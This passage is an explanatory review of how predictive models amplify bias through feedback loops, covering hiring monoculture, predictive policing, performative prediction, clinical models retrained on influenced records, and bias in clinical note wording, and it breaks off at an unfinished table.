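Dong and colleagues also measured the effect in a commercial file of American voters, whose vendor estimates each person's race and records the most likely one. Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, the file undercounted African Americans by 28%, or more than 400,000 people. About 16 percentage points of the undercount came from inaccurate probabilities and 12 from thresholding. Thresholding usually raised the count of white voters because they are the largest group in most states. In Hawaii, where the largest group is Asian, it raised the count of Asian voters instead.

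The researchers removed the thresholding error by assigning all the labels together, so that the totals matched the sum of the probabilities. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 84.1%, whereas picking each label at random according to its probability lowered it to 77.6%. The same method would bring the hiring model back to choosing A 60% of the time. That would stop the amplification but keep the managers' habit of favoring A. An employer who knows the candidates are equally good should want the model to choose A 50% of the time.

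Noisy labels make amplification worse. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" for 53%. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it classified every set as more sad. But when they took the correct labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", the network's bias stayed at 3%. The network relies more on a small bias in the labels when they give it little else to learn from.

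*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that amplification occurs mainly when a model can recognise a person's group more easily than what it has to predict. This may often be the case in hiring, since a CV can reveal someone's gender more clearly than their ability.

### One model for many employers

An applicant rejected by one employer can usually try another. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, only 6.4% of the people who apply to all three are rejected every time. That figure rises to 40% if the employers share one model and one cutoff.

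Researchers call the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the concern that a shared algorithm could lock particular people out of a whole market. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives another example, in which people apply to several banks for loans.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics, which assessed applicants through online games, scored all of them. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, so applicants scored well by playing like the existing staff. The models recommended 58% of applicants on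 average, and a person was unlikely to consider the other applications.

Forty-two of the models served more than one employer, so a rejection at one firm guaranteed a rejection at another. Few people applied to such a pair of firms. More often, an applicant faced different models that used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. Of the people who made four applications, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who made ten applications, 4% got no recommendation, when independent decisions would have left almost nobody in that position. (Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so 4% is about 21 people.)

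For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, so even employers with identical tastes would have had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent employers with separate methods would often reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. Their data show that rejections were correlated, but not how many were mistakes or how much of the correlation came from sharing a vendor.

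For the study, pymetrics also scored 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But among the positions an applicant might plausibly seek, they would have to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

Using different models may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms with the same job description, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated and 75% if every firm had used the same model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found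 shared failures among deployed systems in several fields, and improving the models mostly did not reduce them. Some of these cases were also hard for people. In skin images, for example, dermatologists' mistakes partly predicted the models'.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the problem of monoculture. They argue that a shared hiring algorithm changes which people are left without work, but not how many. If ten firms have one job each, they will hire ten people whether or not they share an algorithm, because once the top candidate has taken a job, the next firm hires the runner-up.

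This is a good objection when the number of places is fixed and firms work down a ranking. It is weaker for lending, since a bank can usually approve everyone above its cutoff, and anyone below a shared cutoff gets no loan anywhere. It also doesn't show that the right people get the jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm loses information that several would provide, and that it tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate. Combining many algorithms into one could recover that information, though they are unsure whether this is practical. They also discuss a proposal by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, that individual firms should randomise some of their decisions.

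Randomising would also produce better data. If every employer rejects the same kinds of people, no employer will have data on how those people would have performed, and a later model will have no data from which to correct the earlier one's mistakes.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Residents report some of the incidents in these records, and officers discover others while on patrol. The discovered incidents create a feedback loop, because officers can discover crime only where they go.

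*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, and the urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in area A and a black ball for every one in area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, he or she adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

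Suppose that crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The next new ball is red with probability 0.6, which makes 61 red balls out of 101. Otherwise there are still 60 out of 101. The expected share of red balls is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 60%

The same happens from any starting point. If area A has a share s of n records, its expected number after one more record is sn + s, or s(n + 1), so its expected share is still s. The expected share therefore stays at 60% however many years of data the police collect, although equal crime would justify 50%. In any single run the share drifts before it settles, usually between 50% and 70% from this start, but it has no tendency to move towards 50%.

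Allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime amplifies differences in crime rates. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. If A starts with 60% of the records, 60 of every 100 patrols go there and find six crimes on average, while the 40 in B find 4.4. A therefore supplies only 58% of the new records, and its share of the total falls. The decline continues even after B overtakes A, because B's share of new records is, on average, always larger than its share of existing ones. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets almost all patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

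The process can take a long time. A rough calculation suggests that, with rates this close, the officer would have to discover nearly 7,000 more crimes before the two areas were even level. It is faster when the rates differ more or when the software discards old records.

Concern about this loop grew out of a 2016 simulation in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac modelled police in Oakland, California, using PredPol to find drug crime. Police in Los Angeles and other cities were already using the program. Lum and Isaac gave it Oakland's police records and compared its predictions with an artificial population of likely drug users, based on public health data. As they fed the simulated officers' discoveries back into the program, its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use, and it kept sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

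Ensign and colleagues put Lum and Isaac's data into their urn model. The two areas with the most records started with 609 and 379 incidents and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. In proportion to these rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days, in which each record had a 1% chance of being dropped each day.

Their correction discounts each discovery by the chance of a patrol. If police go to area A 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the incidents they discover there. In B, where they go 10% of the time, it ignores 10%. More generally, if the patrol shares are s and 1 − s and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the expected additions are

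- from A: s × λ_A × (1 − s)
- from B: (1 − s) × λ_B × s

The patrol shares cancel out of the ratio, which leaves λ_A to λ_B. Another method, which discards nothing, is to divide each count by the chance of a patrol. In the example with equal rates, if 60 patrols find six crimes and the other 40 find four, the adjusted counts are 6/0.6 and 4/0.4, which both equal 10.

The correction worked in the urn simulations. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input in the same way, its predictions fluctuated around the right ratio instead of drifting further from it. But the correction works only if every area has some chance of a patrol. If police always go to the area with the highest prediction, the other area produces no discoveries to reweight. Officers must also discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If they stop and search people more readily in one area, the correction will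 count the extra arrests as extra crime.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. When reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. This error is much smaller than if the area got 100%, but the result holds only if residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and neighbourhoods that distrust the police may report less.

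### When people respond to predictions

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge more interest, and the higher payments may cause a default. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that affect the population they predict.

Suppose that when a bank forecasts an average default rate of p, the actual rate is 8% + 0.5p. A forecast of 10% leads to 13% of borrowers defaulting. The bank retrains its model, forecasts 13% and gets 14.5%. The next forecast leads to 15.25%, and the sequence approaches 16%. A forecast of 16% is a *stable point* because it matches the actual rate, 8% + 0.5 × 16% = 16%, so retraining doesn't change it. If the effect of the forecast were 1.2p instead of 0.5p, the forecasts would go from 10% to 20% to 32% and keep rising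 until almost everyone defaulted.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the general theory, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the data that result from using it. Retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average error, or *loss*, on the data that the previous model produced:

θ_next = the θ that minimises loss on D(θ_current)

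Three quantities determine whether this is certain to settle down:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- β is the most that a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, which training uses to adjust the model.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A strongly curved loss has one clearly best model.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to 16% halves each round. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge when εβ/γ is above 1 or when the loss isn't smooth or curved enough. Some problems have no stable point.

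Retraining can converge to a bad result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model that produced them. The bank's forecast of 16% is accurate partly because the bank acts on it. If the bank charged everyone as though they carried no risk, only 8% would default. A stable point can also be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which ordinary retraining can converge to the only stable point, even though it has the highest loss of any available model.

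This theory generally assumes the bank sees every applicant's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends it to cases where only accepted applicants have outcomes. In the paper's central example, every applicant would repay, but 90% have a feature x of −1 and 10% have +1. The model has a single weight θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It accepts anyone for whom θx is at least 0, and its estimated chance of repayment rises with θx.

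If the bank could see every outcome, the best weight would be 0. Any higher weight would improve the estimates for the 10% but worsen them for the 90%. At 0, the bank accepts everyone. But if it starts with a weight slightly above 0, it accepts only people with x = +1, and all of them repay. A higher weight always improves the estimates for these people, so retraining on them alone raises it to B. The bank refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and its records contain no sign of a mistake.

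The distance from the stable solution is B, which can be arbitrarily large. The example is deliberately extreme, because a normal scorecard would have a constant term that could represent a high repayment rate for everyone. Nobody in the example reacts to the model, so missing outcomes cause all of the error.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each refused applicant a range of possible repayment rates, based on similar people the lender accepted in the past, and training the model against roughly the worst case in that range. They prove that this keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable solution. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, their method came closer to that solution than training only on accepted applicants did. The method requires the lender to know how quickly repayment can change between similar applicants. A lender with a strict cutoff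 cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone, but in one version of the simulation the researchers estimated it by approving a small number of applicants at random.

### Breaking the loops

Random approvals would help with most of these retraining problems because they provide outcomes for cases the model did not choose. Their rate can fall over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) shows that when a decision-maker has no features to tell people apart, the best policy starts with a lenient cutoff and tightens it as outcomes accumulate. A police force could similarly assign some patrols by lottery, although more patrols also mean more stops and arrests for people who live in the selected areas.

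Random approvals won't stop a forecast from causing the outcome it predicts. In the bank example, they would only confirm that 16% of borrowers default at the current interest rates. To discover that its rates cause some of the defaults, the bank would have to charge similar borrowers different rates. Making rates depend less on the forecast would lower ε, so retraining would be more likely to settle and, in this example, fewer borrowers would default.

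A feedback loop can also form when a model influences the staff who label its training data. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, a new group of people first judged sets of faces on their own and called 49.9% of them "sad". They then saw the biased network's answer after each judgement. By the last block of trials, they were calling 61% of the sets "sad" even before seeing the network's answer. If an employer retrained a model on the judgements of recruiters who had worked with it, the new labels could contain some of the old model's bias. Having some recruiters work without seeing the model's scores would provide a comparison.

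The evidence for amplification at first use is fairly direct, since the voter file was a commercial product and the pymetrics scores affected real applicants. The evidence for amplification through retraining comes mostly from mathematics and simulation. The Oakland studies started with real police records but simulated everything that followed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, found that many proposed solutions had been tried only on theoretical models or synthetic data. The simulations show that a loop can run away under stated conditions. To find out how often real loops do, an organisation would have to keep every version of its model and the outcomes from a random sample of cases in each round.

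## Retraining clinical models on records they have influenced

Once a hospital's doctors start seeing a model's predictions, those predictions may distort the labels in new patient records, which the hospital may later use to retrain the model. A false alarm can make similar patients look sicker than they are, and a successful warning can make them look healthier.

### A false alarm that becomes a diagnosis

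Suppose a model wrongly flags a feverish patient as having sepsis. The doctor is unsure, accepts the suggestion, prescribes antibiotics and records the diagnosis. The patient actually has a viral infection and would have recovered without the antibiotics, but nothing in her file contradicts the diagnosis. At the next retraining she counts as a case of sepsis, so the model estimates a higher risk for similar patients. This is more likely when clinicians show *automation bias*, which *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes as deferring to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct.

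Medicine had similar feedback loops before it used clinical models. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* points out that studies of diagnosed cases shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which then shapes whom they diagnose.

A false alarm can also cause the outcome it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, give the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. If the doctors believe it and switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without treating the illness, the patient may die. The label is then accurate, but it records the effect of the prediction.

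### A correct warning that looks like a mistake

Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with both confusion and low blood pressure. Without a warning, doctors often realise too late how ill these patients are, and 300 die. A model trained on their records correctly gives such patients a 30% risk of death, and the hospital sends an alert for any risk above 20%. In the first year of alerts, staff treat the patients sooner and only 120 die. The alerts have saved 180 lives, but the new records show a death rate of 12%.

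If the hospital retrains the model on the latest year alone, the new model sends no alerts for these patients, and 300 die again. The next retraining brings the alerts back, and the cycle repeats. Keeping older records only delays the problem. The death rate averages 21% across the year before the alerts and the first year with them, so the alerts continue. After a second year with alerts, the average falls to 18%, and the alerts stop.

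The pneumonia patients with asthma looked safe for the same reason, although there the doctors' own routine had lowered the death rate.

### Simulations of false alarms

Adam and colleagues used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death, to simulate the effect of false alarms. They trained models on the earliest years and updated them up to 2019. When a model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation changed the patient's label to "died" with a probability that represented clinicians' trust in the model.

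When clinicians fully trusted the model, the false-alarm rate (the share of survivors the model had predicted would die) started at 20% and kept rising. Updating the model each year worked much better than leaving it unchanged when false alarms could not change labels, but worse when they could.

In one experiment, the pairwise score stayed stable over 50 updates while the false-alarm rate climbed. The score depends only on how a model ranks patients, so moving the cutoff doesn't change it. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients a year who would survive with treatment, and it sets the cutoff so that the model flags 20% of recorded survivors. In the first year the model wrongly flags 180 patients, and in the worst case all of them die, leaving 720 survivors in the records. To flag 20% of these 720, the hospital has to lower the cutoff enough to include another 144 patients. The following year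 the model flags 324 of the 900, or 36%, and the year after that 49%, even if it ranks patients in the same order throughout.

Adam and colleagues also tried a version in which clinicians trusted the model less as its false-alarm rate rose. This slowed the rise considerably for one type of model but didn't help with another, because the simulated clinicians judged each model by its errors on the original training data, where the second model's false-alarm rate had gone down. Real clinicians would find it even harder to judge a model, since they seldom learn that a particular alarm was false.

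*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared two models. One had a 20% false-alarm rate, but simulated corrections kept half of its errors from becoming labels. The other had a 10% rate, and all of its errors became labels. Both added about the same number of wrong labels to the first update, but the model with the 20% rate deteriorated less. A stricter cutoff removes only errors close to the cutoff, whereas the simulated corrections also removed some of the model's more confident mistakes.

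The update rule made a large difference. The false-alarm rate rose least when the team added each new year of data to the original training set, and most when they adjusted the model using only the newest records. Refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it because it adapts quickly when a hospital changes its record system. Updating more often did extra harm only when the team discarded old records.

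Simpler models held up better than large neural networks, which can memorise wrong labels more easily. A stricter initial cutoff also helped. On the hospital data, the cutoff that initially gave the best balance between missed deaths and false alarms had a 19% false-alarm rate. A cutoff with a 9% rate looked slightly worse at first but gave better results over the years.

The most effective repair was to update the model without any of the patients it had flagged. In the 2020 simulations, this worked almost as well as removing all the wrong labels and no others. But it also improved the pairwise score when there was no feedback, so part of the benefit may be specific to these data. Methods that tried to identify individual wrong labels did worse. On a set of credit records, none of them found the errors caused by the model more reliably than chance.

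All these experiments show what could happen under harsh assumptions. In most of the 2022 experiments, for example, every false alarm became a label.

### Simulations of successful warnings

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated the effects of successful warnings with 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. They set each model's cutoff to catch 90% of the cases and measured its specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate). They tested three scenarios:

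- A hospital retrains a mortality model after using it. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A hospital uses a model for acute kidney injury, then builds a mortality model from the resulting records. The mortality model had 8% to 15% lower specificity than it would have had without the earlier model.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Each reduced the other's "effective accuracy" by 1% to 28%.

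*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that specificity in the first scenario fell from 0.44 to 0.27 even though warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. This would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 for every 1,000 survivors. Performance mostly stabilised after two or three rounds, and the average specificity over all rounds fell less, from 0.60 to 0.48. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the example with 1,000 patients.

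The damage was surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and they may not have been its only cause. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classified as safe, and that these patients died. If one patient in ten would otherwise have died, this neglect adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the warnings prevented. Records of patients who look healthy but have the label "died" are particularly harmful here, because a model that must catch 90% of deaths may have to flag many healthy-looking people to include them.

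In the second scenario, kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing the injury can also prevent the death. The training data had 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When warnings prevented half of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted, 185 of those 404 deaths disappeared from the records. A team building a mortality model could therefore unknowingly train it on records that another team's model has changed.

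The losses in the third scenario depend heavily on how the simulation defined an invalid prediction. Whenever staff acted on one model's prediction, the simulation counted the other model's existing prediction as invalid, on the assumption that the patient's condition had changed. In reality, some treatments would barely affect the other prediction. The result still supports recalculating all of a patient's scores after any major change in treatment.

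### A warning system on real wards

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn staff when patients on its medical wards may deteriorate. Before deciding whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to find out how much the model had changed its own data (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025). They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to take further action when they agreed with an alert.

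The team then retrained models under various assumptions about how often an alert prevents a bad outcome. A rate of 10% best fitted the observations at St. Michael's. Contaminated labels changed the pairwise score by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up. If each of five retrainings lowered the score by 1.5%, for example, it would fall from 0.80 to 0.74.

This is much milder than the worst result from Vaid and colleagues, where the pairwise score fell by 9.5%, from 0.82 to 0.74, after one retraining. The assumption about neglected patients may explain some of the difference, as may the different patients. Colacci and colleagues' figures probably describe an ordinary hospital better, because they started from what clinicians did. But nobody can directly observe that an alert prevented a death, so the 10% is an estimate. It comes from 100 alerts at one hospital, and the retraining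 was an experiment.

Before retraining, the team also tried removing patients who had triggered an alert but had not deteriorated, since the alert might have saved them. They concluded that this may reduce the contamination.

### When a good score hides harm

Hospitals commonly monitor a model by checking whether its predictions stay accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can pass this check while harming patients, even without retraining.

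The main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Suppose a medical centre treats everyone, then decides to spare patients the side effects if they will probably die soon. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken the treatment away from the people it helped most.

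With some invented numbers for 500 patients of each kind, the results could look like this:

| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Pairwise score | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model has cost 100 people their lives within six months, and its score has gone up.

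The proof covers models with one yes-or-no feature, used where either everyone or no one previously got the treatment. There, a new rule changes the treatment of only one group. If the group with the worse outlook loses a treatment that works, its survival falls while the other group's stays the same. The survival rates move further apart, so the feature separates survivors from non-survivors better. In simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 on the pairwise score without unusually strong treatment effects. The proof doesn't cover models with many features or hospitals that already treated only some patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

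A model can also be *self-defeating*, meaning that its predictions prevent the outcomes they describe. Suppose the hospital with the 1,000 high-risk patients also has 9,000 others with a 2% risk of death. Before the alerts, the model's pairwise score is 0.78. After the alerts save 180 people, the score drops to 0.65, even though the model flags the same patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports the same effect in simulations with a published hospital model and warns that a hospital might abandon an effective model because of it.

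A falling score can also be a sign of harm. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only high-risk patients, the score could fall because low-risk patients are dying without treatment. To interpret a change in the score, the hospital has to know whom it treated before and whom it treats now.

Checking whether predicted risks match actual rates doesn't solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the predictions match both before and after a hospital starts using the model, the model has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect. For example, if a model predicted that 30% of high-risk patients would die, and 30% still died after its alerts began, the alerts would have been accurate but would not have reduced deaths.

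### Comparing the remedies

One option is never to retrain, but the model may become less accurate as patients and treatments change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on records from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years. Its average pairwise score was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. A hospital might accept that loss for a while, but the loss could grow.

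If the hospital does retrain, it needs to know the risk without an alert, which is 30% for the 1,000 patients in the example. The table shows what different methods would estimate after one year of alerts. For the third row, suppose doctors ignored the alert for 200 patients who looked well, and 20 of those patients died.

| Method | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Use the latest year | 12% |
| Add the year before the alerts | 21% |
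| Use only alerted patients whom doctors didn't treat | 10% |
| Use both years, but drop alerted patients who survived | 37.5% |
| Use both years, but drop all alerted patients | 30% |
| Withhold alerts from 100 patients chosen at random | about 30%, give or take 5 points |

Colacci and colleagues tested a repair that drops only the survivors. It overcorrects here because it removes the 700 patients who would have lived anyway along with the 180 whom the alerts saved, while keeping all 120 deaths. Dropping everyone who triggered an alert gives the right answer, but all the data on high-risk patients then predates the alerts. If a new drug later halved their risk, the retrained model would not reflect it.

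*Modelling treatment* means making counterfactual predictions, as in the earlier methods for care programmes. The third row shows how the simplest version fails when doctors act on signs they don't record, and weighting patients by their recorded features wouldn't fix this. The method also runs short of data when doctors follow the model closely. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated a system that tracks a model's accuracy on patients who got only standard care. When clinicians treated nearly everyone above a 50% predicted risk, the system took much longer to detect a decline in accuracy that mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated.

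Most of these methods depend on logging, though logging doesn't produce an estimate by itself. The hospital has to record which patients triggered an alert, when a clinician saw it and what the clinician did next. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking this immediately, since a model's effects otherwise stay in the records unmarked. They also tried adding a feature to the retrained model for whether staff had acted on a prediction, but the model relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

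A log should ideally include what the clinician thought before seeing the prediction. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion both before and after seeing it, for a random fraction of patients to avoid disrupting work. This could reveal that a doctor diagnosed sepsis only because of the model's prediction, but it would not show how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

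### What it costs to withhold an alert

The only way to get up-to-date evidence about the risk without alerts is to withhold some at random. In the example, withholding alerts from 100 patients would cause 18 more deaths (30 instead of 12). Withholding them from ten patients would cause about two more deaths, but the risk estimate would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, which is too imprecise to set a threshold.

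This calculation assumes that the alerts work, which a hospital often doesn't know when it introduces them. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* combined randomised trials and found no overall advantage for alerts based on predictive models. Studies without randomisation can overstate the benefit. In a sepsis system discussed in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, hospital deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. Staff may have responded faster to patients who were more obviously infected, or on shifts with more nurses, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference.

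A comparison group without alerts is easier to defend while the benefit of alerts is uncertain, because its patients still get ordinary care and the alerts might even distract staff. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, in which randomly chosen caregivers see the predictions and others don't. This is more practical than switching alerts off patient by patient, since a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start to treat similar patients differently even when their alerts are off.

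Some comparison groups don't require taking alerts away from anyone. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes an evaluation of CHARTwatch that compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions from before and after the system began with 8,470 admissions to specialist units that had no alerts. The units weren't chosen at random, so they may have changed over time for other reasons. A hospital that can't introduce a system everywhere at once could choose at random which wards get it first.

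Withholding alerts is harder to justify once a trial has shown a large benefit. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that warnings from CONCERN, the score based on nurses' record-keeping, reduced deaths by 35.6% in a cluster trial. A hospital that kept withholding such warnings would expose current patients to a known danger to make a later model more accurate. It would do better to keep the existing model, exclude alerted patients from any retraining, and monitor whether deaths among them rise. It could also withhold alerts only from patients just above the cutoff, who have the least to lose, but it would then learn little about patients at the highest risk.

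Checking some other models would burden patients much less. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) studies models that flag blood tests whose results are predictable, so that doctors can cancel them. Nobody learns the result of a cancelled test, but a hospital could carry out a random few of the flagged tests anyway. The patients would lose a little blood, and the hospital would learn whether the model was still predicting results correctly.

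## Language models and text written by institutions

Hospitals and employers also keep large amounts of free text, such as doctors' notes and applicants' CVs. A *language model*, a program trained on very large collections of text to produce more text, can take these documents as input without anyone first turning them into codes. Language models now also write some of these records, label others and score the people described in them, so their output can become training data for later models.

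### Copied passages and stock phrases

Hospital software usually makes a doctor start a new note for each visit, or for each day a patient stays in hospital, so the easiest way to keep old information in view is to copy it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured how often this happens at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia. The study covered all 104 million notes on adult patients from 2015 to 2020 and counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record.

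By this measure, 50.1% of all words were copied. Slightly more than half of the copied text came from the same author and the rest from colleagues. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The method may explain some of the rise, since a passage first written in 2014 would have counted as new in 2015. The method also misses paraphrases, so the true share is probably higher.

Copying text from one clinical note to another can multiply a mistake. If a nurse enters diabetes in the wrong patient's note and nine later notes repeat the passage, the record contains ten statements that all come from one error. Their agreement is not independent evidence that the patient has diabetes. Copying can also keep a symptom in the notes after the patient has recovered.

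Doctors also write in set phrases. A patient "denies" chest pain or "complains" of a headache, and trainees pick up these words from their seniors. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* covered 54,936 admission notes by 1,249 clinicians at one health system. Most notes contained language that casts doubt on the patient's account, and such language was more likely in notes about Black patients than white patients. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* found language supporting the patient's account in only 0.26% of notes, with 18% lower odds for Black patients than for white patients. A doctor may not intend to express doubt by writing "denies", but if doctors use the word more for one group, it carries information about which group a patient belongs to.

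### Whether models learn from the wording

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted the words that named a patient's race from nurses' notes on about 58,000 patients in Boston and New York. Their best model still told Black and white patients apart, with a pairwise score of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Forty-two doctors who read a few of the Boston notes were right 54% of the time, close to chance.

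Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, but others may reflect staff habits. Words for redness and bruising strongly predicted that a patient was white, perhaps because staff overlook these signs on darker skin. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston score only to 0.73.

The team then tested whether a model would use such clues to copy unfair decisions. They took real notes on 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients, randomly assigned an imaginary condition to about half the patients, and invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients. They trained a model on the notes, the condition and the decisions, but not on race. When the invented treatment rate for eligible patients was 10 percentage points lower for Black patients, the model's recommendation rate was 3 points lower for them. When the invented gap was 30 points, the model's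 gap was nearly 10. The model passed on only part of the bias, probably because it could infer race only imperfectly.

In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how judgemental words in medical notes affect a model's predictions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on 566,597 intensive care notes from Boston to predict which patients would die during their stay. They trained it once on the original notes and once after deleting words such as "noncompliant", "abuser" and "combative".

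The word list came from earlier research, including Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022). *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatising language in 2.5% of admission notes, while the list matched 21.5% of the intensive care notes. Many of these matches may be harmless, because the list includes "compliance", which in intensive care often means how easily the lungs stretch.

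With notes from the first 24 hours, the model's F1 score, which falls with both missed deaths and false alarms, was 2.97 points lower for Black patients than for white patients. Deleting the words cut the gap to 0.05 points and left the overall score almost unchanged. With notes from the whole stay, the gap before deletion was only 0.69 points.

In another version, the team deleted the words only from notes by clinicians who shared many patients with colleagues. The score for Black patients then rose to 4.7 points above that for white patients. Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the new gap is larger than the original. Only 7% of the notes were about Black patients, so chance may explain some of these changes.

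Language models add three further ways for errors to get into the records:

| Use | What goes in | What the organisation keeps | How an error could reach later training data |
|---|---|---|---|
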